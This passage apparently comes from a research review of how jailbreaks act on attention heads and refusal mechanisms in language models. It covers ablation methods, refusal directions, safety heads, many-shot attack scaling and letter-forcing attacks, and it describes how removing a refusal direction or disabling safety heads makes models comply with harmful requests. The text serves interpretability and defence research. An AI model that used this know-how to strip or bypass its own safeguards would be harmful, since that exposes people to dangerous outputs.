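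Even the second calculation may set the threshold too low, because some components contribute to almost everything a model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two fast approximations to patching to extract circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Under one method, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

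These circuits included whole MLP blocks as well as heads, and the blocks account for much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, only three of which were heads. Overlap between sets of heads may therefore be less inflated. A simple check is to find the heads that matter for a harmless task that needs little copying, such as answering short factual questions. If eight of those 30 heads are copying heads, an overlap of nine for the jailbreak is unremarkable.

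The heads that two sets share may also not be the ones that produce the effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble that of people with aphasia, a language disorder. The sets found on two speaking tasks shared more heads than expected by chance. But in all seven pairs of sets that shared any heads, removing only the shared heads did not produce the impairment on either task. Removing both sets together mostly scrambled the answers.

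### Ablating the heads and measuring four outcomes

The researcher next ablates the copying heads and measures harmful compliance under the jailbreak, copying of harmless text, refusal of plain harmful requests, and help with plain harmless requests. The table shows invented results for a model before ablation and five possible patterns afterward.

| Pattern | Harmful compliance under the jailbreak | Harmless copying | Refusal of plain harmful requests | Help with plain harmless requests |
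|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 80% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Necessary, but no more than for other answers | 20% | 30% | 90% | 35% |
| Special dependence | 20% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe removal | 20% | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| More refusal of everything | 20% | 30% | 99% | 35% |
| Not needed | 78% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

Harmful compliance falls to 20% in four of the five patterns, so attack success alone can't distinguish them. If help with harmless requests falls just as far, the heads are necessary for answering in general, not just for the jailbreak. To show that the jailbreak especially depends on the heads, a study must find that the model still helps with harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble the jailbreak in form. For a many-shot jailbreak, these could be harmless questions after an equally long series of harmless examples.

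For the first two claims, harmless copying should fall after the ablation, because this confirms that the ablation removed copying. If it doesn't fall, other heads may have taken over, and the experiment hasn't tested whether the jailbreak needs copying. Safe removal, however, requires harmless copying to survive, so an ablation that eliminates copying altogether can't be safe. At best, a defender can find a subset of copying heads that the jailbreak needs more than ordinary copying does. The safe-removal pattern would justify removing that subset, but it would be weak evidence that the jailbreak works by copying.

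The two refusal-related columns help detect a model that has simply become more cautious. This is hard to see in a rise from 90% to 99%, so the harmless requests should include some that sound harmful, which a more cautious model would refuse first.

A double dissociation is stronger evidence than any drop in attack success alone. In a double dissociation, ablating one set of heads impairs one behaviour but not a second, and ablating another set impairs the second but not the first. If ablating copying heads stops the jailbreak but leaves factual answers intact, the jailbreak might just be more fragile, since a long, detailed answer is easier to derail than a one-word fact. But if ablating an equally large set of fact-recalling heads also ruins the factual answers and leaves the jailbreak working, fragility can't explain both results.

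To separate copying from learning a task, the researcher should use function vector heads as the second set. They would ablate each set while leaving the other intact, and measure the effect on both the jailbreak and verbatim copying. If the jailbreak fails only without the function vector heads, and copying fails only without the copying heads, then the jailbreak depends on the function vector heads.

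Such clean results are possible but uncommon. Feucht and colleagues came close when they separated verbatim copying from copying of meaning in Llama-2-7B, but in OLMo-2-7B, ablating the heads that copy meaning also damaged copying of nonsense. In Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with the second method. For addition, however, ablating the components unique to its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on that task and 25% on the others.

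### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zero, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's outputs on many other prompts in turn and averages the results. These methods can identify different heads as important. For example, one head might write the value 10 on every prompt, while another writes +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. Zero ablation changes the first head's output far more, and may do great damage if later layers rely on that constant 10. Mean ablation leaves the first head's output unchanged and removes only the variation in the second. Both results are valid, but only the second head carries information about the prompt.

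Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts an average output, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different outputs. The average of +1 and −1 is 0, an output the second head in the example never produces.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes mean and resample ablation as deleting only information that varies across the chosen prompts. Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output with its average over many-shot jailbreaks in which every example begins with the same agreeable phrase. The average still includes the head's response to that phrase, so the jailbreak may still work even if it depends on the head. Averaging over ordinary harmless text instead would remove that response.

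Li and Janson (2024) show how much the choice matters in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They point out that an ablation can do damage either by deleting information the model needs or by inserting a misleading value that later layers treat as real information. To reduce the second effect, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. They tested this in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name.

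For the median component, this replacement did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the standard methods therefore came from the replacement values. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful method, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for their own method.

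Deng and colleagues used zero ablation to sort heads into safety heads and continuation heads, so some of their labels might change under another method. Yin and Steinhardt, however, repeated their mean ablations with zeros and with the outputs of other randomly chosen heads, and their main findings held. A jailbreak result that holds under at least two methods is much more convincing than one that depends on zero ablation.

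A simple programming mistake can be worse than a poor choice of method. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs by multiplying them by an output matrix, so zeroing a slice of the result does not ablate one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared this mistake with ablating heads before the multiplication, on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The two measures of importance were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads had none in common.

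### Controls

For the comparison with random heads, the researcher should draw 50 heads from the same layers as the copying heads, leaving out any that are also good at copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excludes the top 300 heads by induction score from its random draws. The researcher should also repeat the draw, because a single set of heads could give an unusual result by chance. Huang used 1,000 draws, and chose the important heads on one half of the data before measuring their effect on the other.

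Removing random heads may still damage the model less overall than removing copying heads. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) raises this problem for experiments that compare damaged models with human brain recordings, and suggests matching ablations by how much they harm language modelling overall. In a jailbreak study, this might mean removing 80 random heads to match the harm from removing 50 copying heads. The researcher should also vary the number of copying heads removed. If the jailbreak fails only when so many are gone that the model can barely write, the copying heads probably have no special role in it.

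Some experiments leave the heads in place and block their attention to the jailbreak text. The control is to block an equal amount of attention to other text. Matching the number of blocked tokens isn't enough, because a few tokens, often including the first in the prompt, can receive far more attention than the rest.

Another control is to ablate the copying heads in the base model, which has no trained refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. If this reduces harmful continuations as much as it does in the assistant, the heads probably help the model continue text in general. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) applied both the equal-attention and base-model controls to a prefill jailbreak.

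A return to refusal also doesn't prove that a patch has restored the model's recognition of harm. In a small Qwen model under a prefill jailbreak, Kwon replaced the residual stream at the start of the answer with its average from harmful requests, and the refusal rate rose to 100%. Using the average from harmless requests also raised it to 100%. Apparently, almost any disruption at that point broke the continuation, and the model then refused.

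Finally, someone has to read the outputs, because gibberish can raise or lower the attack success rate depending on the scoring. Deng and colleagues cut answers off at 32 tokens, and their judge counted every answer without actionable harmful content as a failed attack. They would therefore have labelled a head as a continuation head even if removing it only garbled the model's writing. Reporting a separate measure of coherence alongside the attack success rate would expose this problem.

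### Shared heads can do different jobs

If the overlap is large, the ablation stops the jailbreak and every control gives the expected result, then the jailbreak depends on heads that copy harmless text. But those heads might be doing something other than copying during the jailbreak.

Language models often reuse the same heads for different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives induction heads as an obvious example, since they contribute to many kinds of task in unexpected ways. It also found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their heads. Some researchers have taken such sharing as evidence of a shared algorithm, but Li and Subramani object that the shared components might be ones that every task needs.

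A head's role can change with the instruction even when the rest of the prompt stays the same. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which points in a small network are connected. One instruction asked whether a path runs from A through B to C, and another asked whether A connects directly to C. They slightly changed the output of an early head and measured the response in later heads. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Falcon model, changing only the instruction more than doubled the early head's influence on one later head.

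They then edited an early activation in two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, so that each model reported a different fact from the one the instruction asked for. The prompt didn't change, but the same later heads now responded mainly to the other fact. A head that copies tokens in repeated random text could likewise carry something else in a jailbreak, such as a representation of the task.

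A researcher can check this by disabling only the head's copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a way to do this for few-shot tasks. The method blocks the attention pattern that defines induction, in which a head attends to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, and leaves the rest of the head's attention unchanged. If blocking this pattern weakens a jailbreak as much as removing the whole head does, the jailbreak probably uses the head for induction. If the jailbreak still works with the pattern blocked but fails with the head removed, the head is contributing in some other way.

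## How refusal is computed and how it acts on heads that fetch answers

Refusal depends on attention heads too. If some heads help a model both copy and refuse, removing them could make the model easier to misuse. Two studies of multiple-choice questions suggest that the same heads can be involved in both refusing and fetching an answer, though neither measured whether those heads also copy.

### Recognising harm and declining

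To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then decline, and researchers can separate these two stages inside the model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the user's instruction and a different refusal direction at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful.

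*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests differed most around layer 9, though the difference was weak even at that point. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal came later, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests was almost at right angles to the direction of this later change, with a cosine of at most 0.10 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction). A model can therefore detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse much more often in some than in others.

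The information also has to move to later positions in the text. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) applied activation patching to 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Patching had a strong effect at the harmful word, beginning in the early layers. The effect peaked in the middle layers, at the tokens just after that word, and was weaker further on. Only attention heads move information between positions, so some heads must carry the signal forward.

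Most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests also seems to come from heads. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared what heads and MLPs write to the residual stream at the last token. The MLPs pushed towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several heads pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts, but had no effect or pushed the other way on harmless ones. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) tests whether disabling early heads that may trigger a refusal changes what later heads contribute.

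### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of the second stage in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They began studying directions after their search for a compact refusal circuit gave them little insight, as they explain in an earlier blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024).

To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average residual stream from the other:

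$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this for every layer and for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, then kept the one vector that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. With $\hat r$ for the same vector scaled to length one, they made two interventions:

$$x' = x + r \;\;\text{(addition)}, \qquad x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x) \;\;\text{(ablation)}$$

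Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful instructions and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference $r$ is (4, 0). Adding $r$ to a harmless instruction's (1, 3) gives (5, 3), which looks harmful. Ablation removes everything along the refusal direction, so a harmful instruction's (5, 3) becomes (0, 3).

In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablating the direction made the models answer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. In the largest model from each of five families, ablation changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern topics that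 models tend to refuse.

Ablating the direction worked less well when Llama-2-7B had its default system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. The model then complied with only 22.6% of harmful requests, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their method compares harmful with harmless instructions, so it can't easily separate recognising harm from refusing.

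Later work found that different kinds of refusal have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions for safety refusals clustered together. Yet steering along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablation also left other components of refusal in place. A single direction is therefore useful for controlling refusal, but it doesn't fully describe the mechanism.

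### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so it can settle on refusing at any point in that chain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

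For some prompts, the first sentence written by a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning) determined whether the model complied. Two openings that described the same crime in nearly the same words led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards complying or refusing more gradually.

Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models that answer immediately. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30% of their original value, so refusal in these models seems harder to separate from general ability. Part of the loss may instead come from a small disturbance at every token, which could accumulate over a long chain of thought even if refusal and reasoning used separate components.

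In Qwen3-4B, refusal also seems to depend on where specific heads attend. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that the model gave harmful answers to 22.9% of harmful requests with its thinking mode on and 15.4% with it off. With thinking off, the software inserts an empty block where the chain of thought would go. Some heads, mostly in lower layers, attended strongly to that block when the model refused. Ablating them lowered an internal measure of refusal more than ablating random heads did.

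### Safety heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for safety heads by disabling one head at a time and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed on harmful requests. They assumed that a large change in a model that normally refuses would be a shift towards complying, and then generated full answers to check.

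They disabled heads in two ways. One shrank the head's output to almost nothing, which resembles zero ablation. The other kept the output but flattened the attention, so that at position $i$ the head gave each of the $i$ available tokens the same weight, $1/i$. A flattened head still passes on an average of the whole prompt, but it can no longer give the harmful part more weight than the rest.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, flattening the highest-scoring head for each request raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64 with no jailbreak prompt. In Vicuna-7B, another model built on Llama-2-7B, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. When the researchers flattened each of Llama's 1,024 heads in turn, most made almost no difference, and the most important head was in layer 2.

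Results were similar when they chose heads for a whole set of requests. Flattening three such heads raised the attack success rate on Llama by 0.72 for one set and 0.68 for another. Flattening more heads produced a smaller increase, partly because the model began to produce nonsense, which counted as a failed attack.

The researchers chose heads for a whole set by shrinking outputs, yet shrinking the chosen heads' outputs had almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract information about harm from the request. That is plausible, but flattening can also do damage by passing a misleading value to later layers. The two methods also picked mostly different heads. A fairer test would shrink the outputs of the heads that flattening picked.

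These heads seem to come largely from pretraining. The most important ones in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna overlapped considerably. When Zhou and colleagues gave the chat model the base model's attention parameters and changed nothing else, it remained almost as safe as before. Retrieval heads also stay largely the same from base model to chat model. Refusal training may therefore use heads that already read from the context, in which case some overlap with copying heads would be unsurprising.

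Flattening the safety heads did little harm to performance on five short tests of reading and reasoning. None of these tests measures verbatim copying or retrieval from long documents, so the results don't rule out that some safety heads may also do that work.

### Attacks that silence heads

If refusal needs heads to attend to the harmful request, a jailbreak might work by preventing that. Arditi and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen-1.8B when they studied the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. On a plain harmful request, these heads attended mainly to the instruction. Adding an optimised suffix that jailbroke the model shifted their attention to the suffix, and their contribution to refusal dropped sharply. Random suffixes of the same length had much less effect.

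A head's attention weights sum to one, so text that draws more attention leaves less for the request. But drawing attention away from the request may not be enough to defeat a refusal, since the added text in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* drew just as much attention when the model refused. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, published in June 2026, studied more kinds of attack and found that heads respond in opposite ways. The researchers traced the refusal direction in a middle layer backwards through each head's value and output matrices to find the output from each earlier head that would push the stream towards refusal. They then scored every head by how strongly it wrote this output at the end of the instruction.

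They compared the scores on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on the same harmful requests inside jailbreaks that succeeded. The jailbreaks included optimised suffixes, automated rewriting and many-shot prompts. Of about 10,000 attack samples, only 176 gave a usable pair of a refused request and its successful jailbreak in Llama-3-8B, and 378 did in Llama-2-7B.

For each head, they measured how much two sets of scores overlapped:

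$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the distributions of the head's scores on the two kinds of input. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are completely separate. The researchers kept heads whose scores on harmless and harmful requests overlapped by less than 0.5, then tested how the jailbreak affected them. Most kept roughly the same scores. Among the heads whose scores clearly changed, "compromised" heads wrote less towards refusal under attack, and "robust" heads wrote more.

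In Llama-3-8B, 21 of the 416 heads examined were compromised and 17 were robust. In Llama-2-7B, 20 of 480 were compromised and 19 were robust. More than 60% of the compromised heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the robust heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

The researchers tested whether the compromised heads matter by giving the models plain harmful requests and subtracting some of the refusal signal from these heads' outputs. Changing eight heads raised compliance from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Changing all the compromised heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%. Changing the same number of random heads in this way raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%.

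The suppression came from the text the jailbreak added. Compromised and robust heads behaved much alike on the original request. On the added text, the typical compromised head pushed against refusal by about 1.5 standard deviations, while the typical robust head pushed towards it by about the same amount.

As a result, the middle layers still carried signs of harm even when the model complied. On a benchmark of attacks, a detector that read such signals from Gemma-2B scored 0.976 out of 1, while a detector based on whether the model refused scored 0.270. The model evidently still recognized harm in many of the attacks that it failed to refuse.

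In this account, the jailbreak works by silencing heads that support refusal, rather than by making copying too strong. Many of these heads are in the first few layers, before most induction heads. Weakening the copying heads would not restore the refusal heads' signal.

However, the researchers accept that real attacks may also work in other ways. A stronger test would be to run a successful jailbreak, replace the compromised heads' outputs with those from the refused run, and see whether the model refuses again. The main results also combine all the attacks, so they can't show whether many-shot prompts, which are the most likely to use copying, follow the same pattern.

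### Some attacks strengthen heads that favour answering

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that attacks do not all work the same way. The study tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. It measured how much each head's output directly favoured a refusing word such as "Sorry" over an agreeable one such as "Sure". It then tracked the head that most favoured refusal on harmful requests and the head that most favoured agreement on harmless ones.

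The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. A value of 1 is the refusal head's normal strength on a plain harmful request, or the affirmation head's normal strength on a harmless one.

| Input | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
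| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rewriting inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Code completion (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The table doesn't quite support He and colleagues' conclusion that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens affirmation. The optimised suffix and PAIR strengthened the affirmation head but left the refusal head at full strength. GPTFuzz mostly weakened the refusal head. Three other attacks did both. AutoDAN barely affected the affirmation head, and in an example they give, the model began by refusing and then answered anyway, which a measurement at the first token can miss.

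The suffix result also differs from what Arditi and colleagues saw in Qwen-1.8B, where the suffix suppressed the main refusal heads. The models, suffixes and methods differ too. The method used by He and colleagues identifies only heads that directly make particular words more likely, which are mostly in later layers, so it would miss a head in layer 2 that affects refusal through later components.

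An affirmation head that becomes stronger under attack is closer to the overdriving account, but it isn't known to be a copying head. On harmless prompts, the output of Llama-2-7B's affirmation head favoured words that could begin a document, such as "Introduction" and "abstract". He et al. did not test these heads for copying or ablate them, so the heads may only reflect a decision computed elsewhere in the model, and they may not be the same as continuation heads.

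The seven attacks also differed in how harmful their prompts looked in the model's activations. He et al. trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the residual stream at the last token. In Llama-2-7B, the classifiers labeled nested fiction and the two attacks that disguise the request as another task as harmless at every layer, but labeled PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful again by the final layers. The first group may have kept the model from recognizing harm. But refusals also form at the last token, so the classifiers could be detecting that the model is about to refuse rather than that it recognizes harm.

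### Refusal that blocks the correct answer

In these studies, attacks change what the refusal heads do. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that refusal itself interferes with heads that fetch answers. They work at Anthropic and present the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model usually didn't decline openly, but picked the wrong answer about half the time, as it would by guessing.

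The researchers looked for the cause among the model's features, which are directions in its activations that they find with a separate trained model and label by the kinds of text that activate them. One feature marks the correct answer. Under harmful intent, it was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which answer was correct. The failure was in heads that normally attend to the correct answer and copy its letter forward, which Goel and colleagues call answer selection heads.

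An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each is a sum of contributions from features. The score therefore splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_a \sum_b \big(W_Q f_a\big)\cdot\big(W_K g_b\big)$$

Here the $f_a$ are the active features at the position where the model is about to answer, and the $g_b$ are those at the position of a possible answer. A pair with a positive term draws attention to that answer, and a pair with a negative term turns attention away. Under harmful intent, the effect builds up in four steps:

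1. The model marks the correct answer with the "correct answer" feature, and harm-detection features become active in the text that the heads read.
2. At the position where it is about to answer, the model has a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer. It now also has a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when a model detects harm and offers an alternative.
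3. In the answer selection heads, the need for an answer pairs positively with "correct answer", as usual. But "refuse and redirect" pairs negatively with harm detection and lowers the attention score.
4. The correct answer loses much of its advantage. If its score falls below that of the wrong answer, the heads bring forward the wrong letter.

Some invented scores show how this can reverse the result. Suppose a head attends only to the correct answer, which normally scores 4, and a wrong one, which scores 2. Softmax gives the correct answer 88% of the attention. If the harm-related pairs subtract 3 from the correct answer's score and 0.5 from the wrong one's, the scores become 1 and 1.5, and the correct answer's share falls to 38%.

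In a typical answer selection head, the negative pairing was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, so refusal steers the heads away from text that the model has marked as harmful rather than suppressing correctness itself.

Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, 7 points below its original level. This reversed about 87% of the 51.9-point drop. Changing only the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is good evidence that the effect passes through those heads. The researchers did not report a control in which they steered an unrelated feature.

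Harm detection was harder to control. Turning down the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably improve accuracy, perhaps because the model detects harm through many features across many layers. Turning the feature up on the wrong answer, so that both answers looked harmful, restored accuracy to 81%.

The mechanism may extend beyond these questions. Haiku tends to send users to a doctor when they list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, and "refuse and redirect" had a similar negative interaction with a feature for symptoms. The base model answered every question correctly despite the stated intent, so training after pretraining must have created the suppression or brought it into use. That fits Zhou and colleagues' results if this training added a new condition under which existing heads attend elsewhere.

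### Being made to answer with a letter

Conversely, demanding a short answer can suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, November 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, asking each question both with four possible answers and as an open question. Llama refused in about 10% of its answers to the open questions and Qwen3 in about 1%, but both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. In multiple-choice form, each model was about as likely to answer correctly the questions it refused in open form as those it never refused.

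Telling Llama to reply with a single letter made it much less likely to begin a refusal. On questions that it usually refused in open form, listing the options without this instruction gave a probability of around 0.5 for "I", its typical first word in a refusal. Adding the instruction reduced that probability to about 0.05. The instruction is a jailbreak by the usual definition, although the model's answer is only one letter.

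The researchers estimated the most likely next token at each layer. In Llama, the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18 on multiple-choice questions. On open questions, the refusing word became likely gradually, from around layer 11. At that layer, the residual stream on open questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the same questions had a cosine of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

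They then ranked heads by how much they directly raised the scores of the four answer letters, and ablated the top ten. On held-out questions that Llama usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly when multiple-choice, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and that of the refusing word rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. In Qwen3-8B, the correct letter was harder to suppress and refusal did not return.

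The Llama result is fairly weak evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusal, though Epifantsev and colleagues take it as direct evidence. Probabilities have to sum to one, so ablating heads that raise the letters' scores will tend to make every other token more likely, including "I". The odds of "I" against the correct letter rose about eightfold, but lowering the letter's score by 2.1 would produce the same rise with no change to refusal.

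These heads also seem to come too late to be the main cause. They are in layers 24 to 31, while the letter is already likely by layer 18 and the difference along the refusal direction is present at layer 11. The ablated heads probably help write out a choice that the model has mostly made. Measuring whether other non-letter tokens became equally likely would help settle this.

### What removing these heads could do to refusal

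Neither study measured all four outcomes needed to judge whether a developer could safely remove the heads. In the letter study, ablating the heads weakened the attack only a little, with a necessity score of about 0.16 when judged by the probability of the correct letter. In Haiku, the researchers steered a feature and showed that withholding the answer depends on an interaction inside answer selection heads, but they did not test what happens when those heads are removed.

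Neither study reports how its intervention affected harmless copying, refusal of plain harmful requests or help with plain harmless ones. The answer selection heads resemble retrieval heads in that they find the right place in the prompt and bring its content forward. But Goel and colleagues did not run the needle test or the repeated-token test on them, and Epifantsev and colleagues chose their heads by the letters those heads promote.

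Removing answer selection heads would probably remove both the model's usual way of answering these questions and its way of withholding the answers. The model would give more harmful answers only if other heads could fetch them without the same interference. This is possible, since other heads partly compensate when researchers mask retrieval heads.

A more direct concern is that a defender who removes copying heads may accidentally remove a head that carries information about harm, if that head also scores highly for induction or retrieval. Flattening a single safety head made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with most harmful requests. Removing such a head would make the model refuse fewer plain harmful requests, so it could become less safe even if it resisted one kind of jailbreak better. A defender can check for this overlap by scoring the known safety heads on repeated random tokens and needle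 tests before ablating anything.

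## Jailbreaks that work through many examples

Many-shot jailbreaks are the attacks most likely to depend on copying heads. But their resemblance to ordinary in-context learning doesn't show which heads are involved, and long stretches of harmless or meaningless text can sometimes weaken refusals too.

### More examples make harmful answers likelier

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested the attack on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They had a model without safety training write harmful questions and answers, arranged these as an invented dialogue, and put the real request at the end. With eight examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most about 1% of requests. With 205, the rate rose to between 39% and 73%, depending on the type of harm.

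The researchers also measured how probable the model considered particular harmful answers, which reveals progress even when the attack almost never succeeds. The results followed a power law in the number of examples, $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average loss, which is lower when harmful answers are more likely. $C$ sets the scale of the loss, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as the number of examples grows, and $K$ is the level it approaches with unlimited examples.

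Suppose $C$ is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero. With 16 examples, the loss is $10/\sqrt{16} = 2.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. If safety training triples $C$ to 30, the loss rises to 7.5 and the probability drops to about 0.06%. But with 144 examples, the loss is $30/\sqrt{144} = 2.5$ again, so nine times as many examples undo the training. In general, if training multiplies $C$ by $r$, the attacker needs $r^{1/\alpha}$ times as many examples. If $\alpha$ were 0.25, the attacker would need 81 times as many after $C$ tripled.

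In the experiments, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. This was true even when the researchers trained the model to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful examples, then tested it with up to 30. The training made short attacks less likely to work, but each further example still helped the attacker about as much as before.

This would make sense if the attack relies on heads that form in pretraining and change little afterwards, as retrieval heads seem to, but it would fit equally well with any other in-context mechanism that safety training doesn't change.

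### What a shared curve can show

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six harmless tests, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense, and they based their hypothesis of a shared mechanism on this result. The simplest explanation is that the model learns from harmful and harmless examples in the same way.

However, the comparison is fairly loose. The harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0, while most of the jailbreak tests used Claude 2.0. A formula with three adjustable constants can also fit many smooth, falling curves, and a version with a fourth constant fit some of the data better.

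The loss also falls when a model picks up the style of the examples, even if it becomes no more willing to help. The test answers usually came from the same source as the examples, so some of the improvement may have been stylistic. Style can't explain all of the improvement, since the model also gave harmful answers much more often when the researchers sampled its responses.

Their simplified model of the attack shows why the curve can't identify the heads. Early layers gather information about each example at its last token. A single head then attends equally to all these tokens and averages what it finds. If $v_i$ is what the head would write after reading only example $i$, its output after $n$ examples is

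$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

The variance of an average of $n$ independent samples shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. When later layers turn $h_n$ into an answer, the expected probability of success therefore approaches its limit as

$$\mathbb{E}[P_n] \approx P_\infty + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ is a constant. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and it holds whatever the head writes. If $v_i$ represents a token, the head is copying. If it represents a task, the head is acting as a function vector head. The researchers also derive the same exponent from a different cause, which is that a longer prompt leaves the head with less attention for the very first token.

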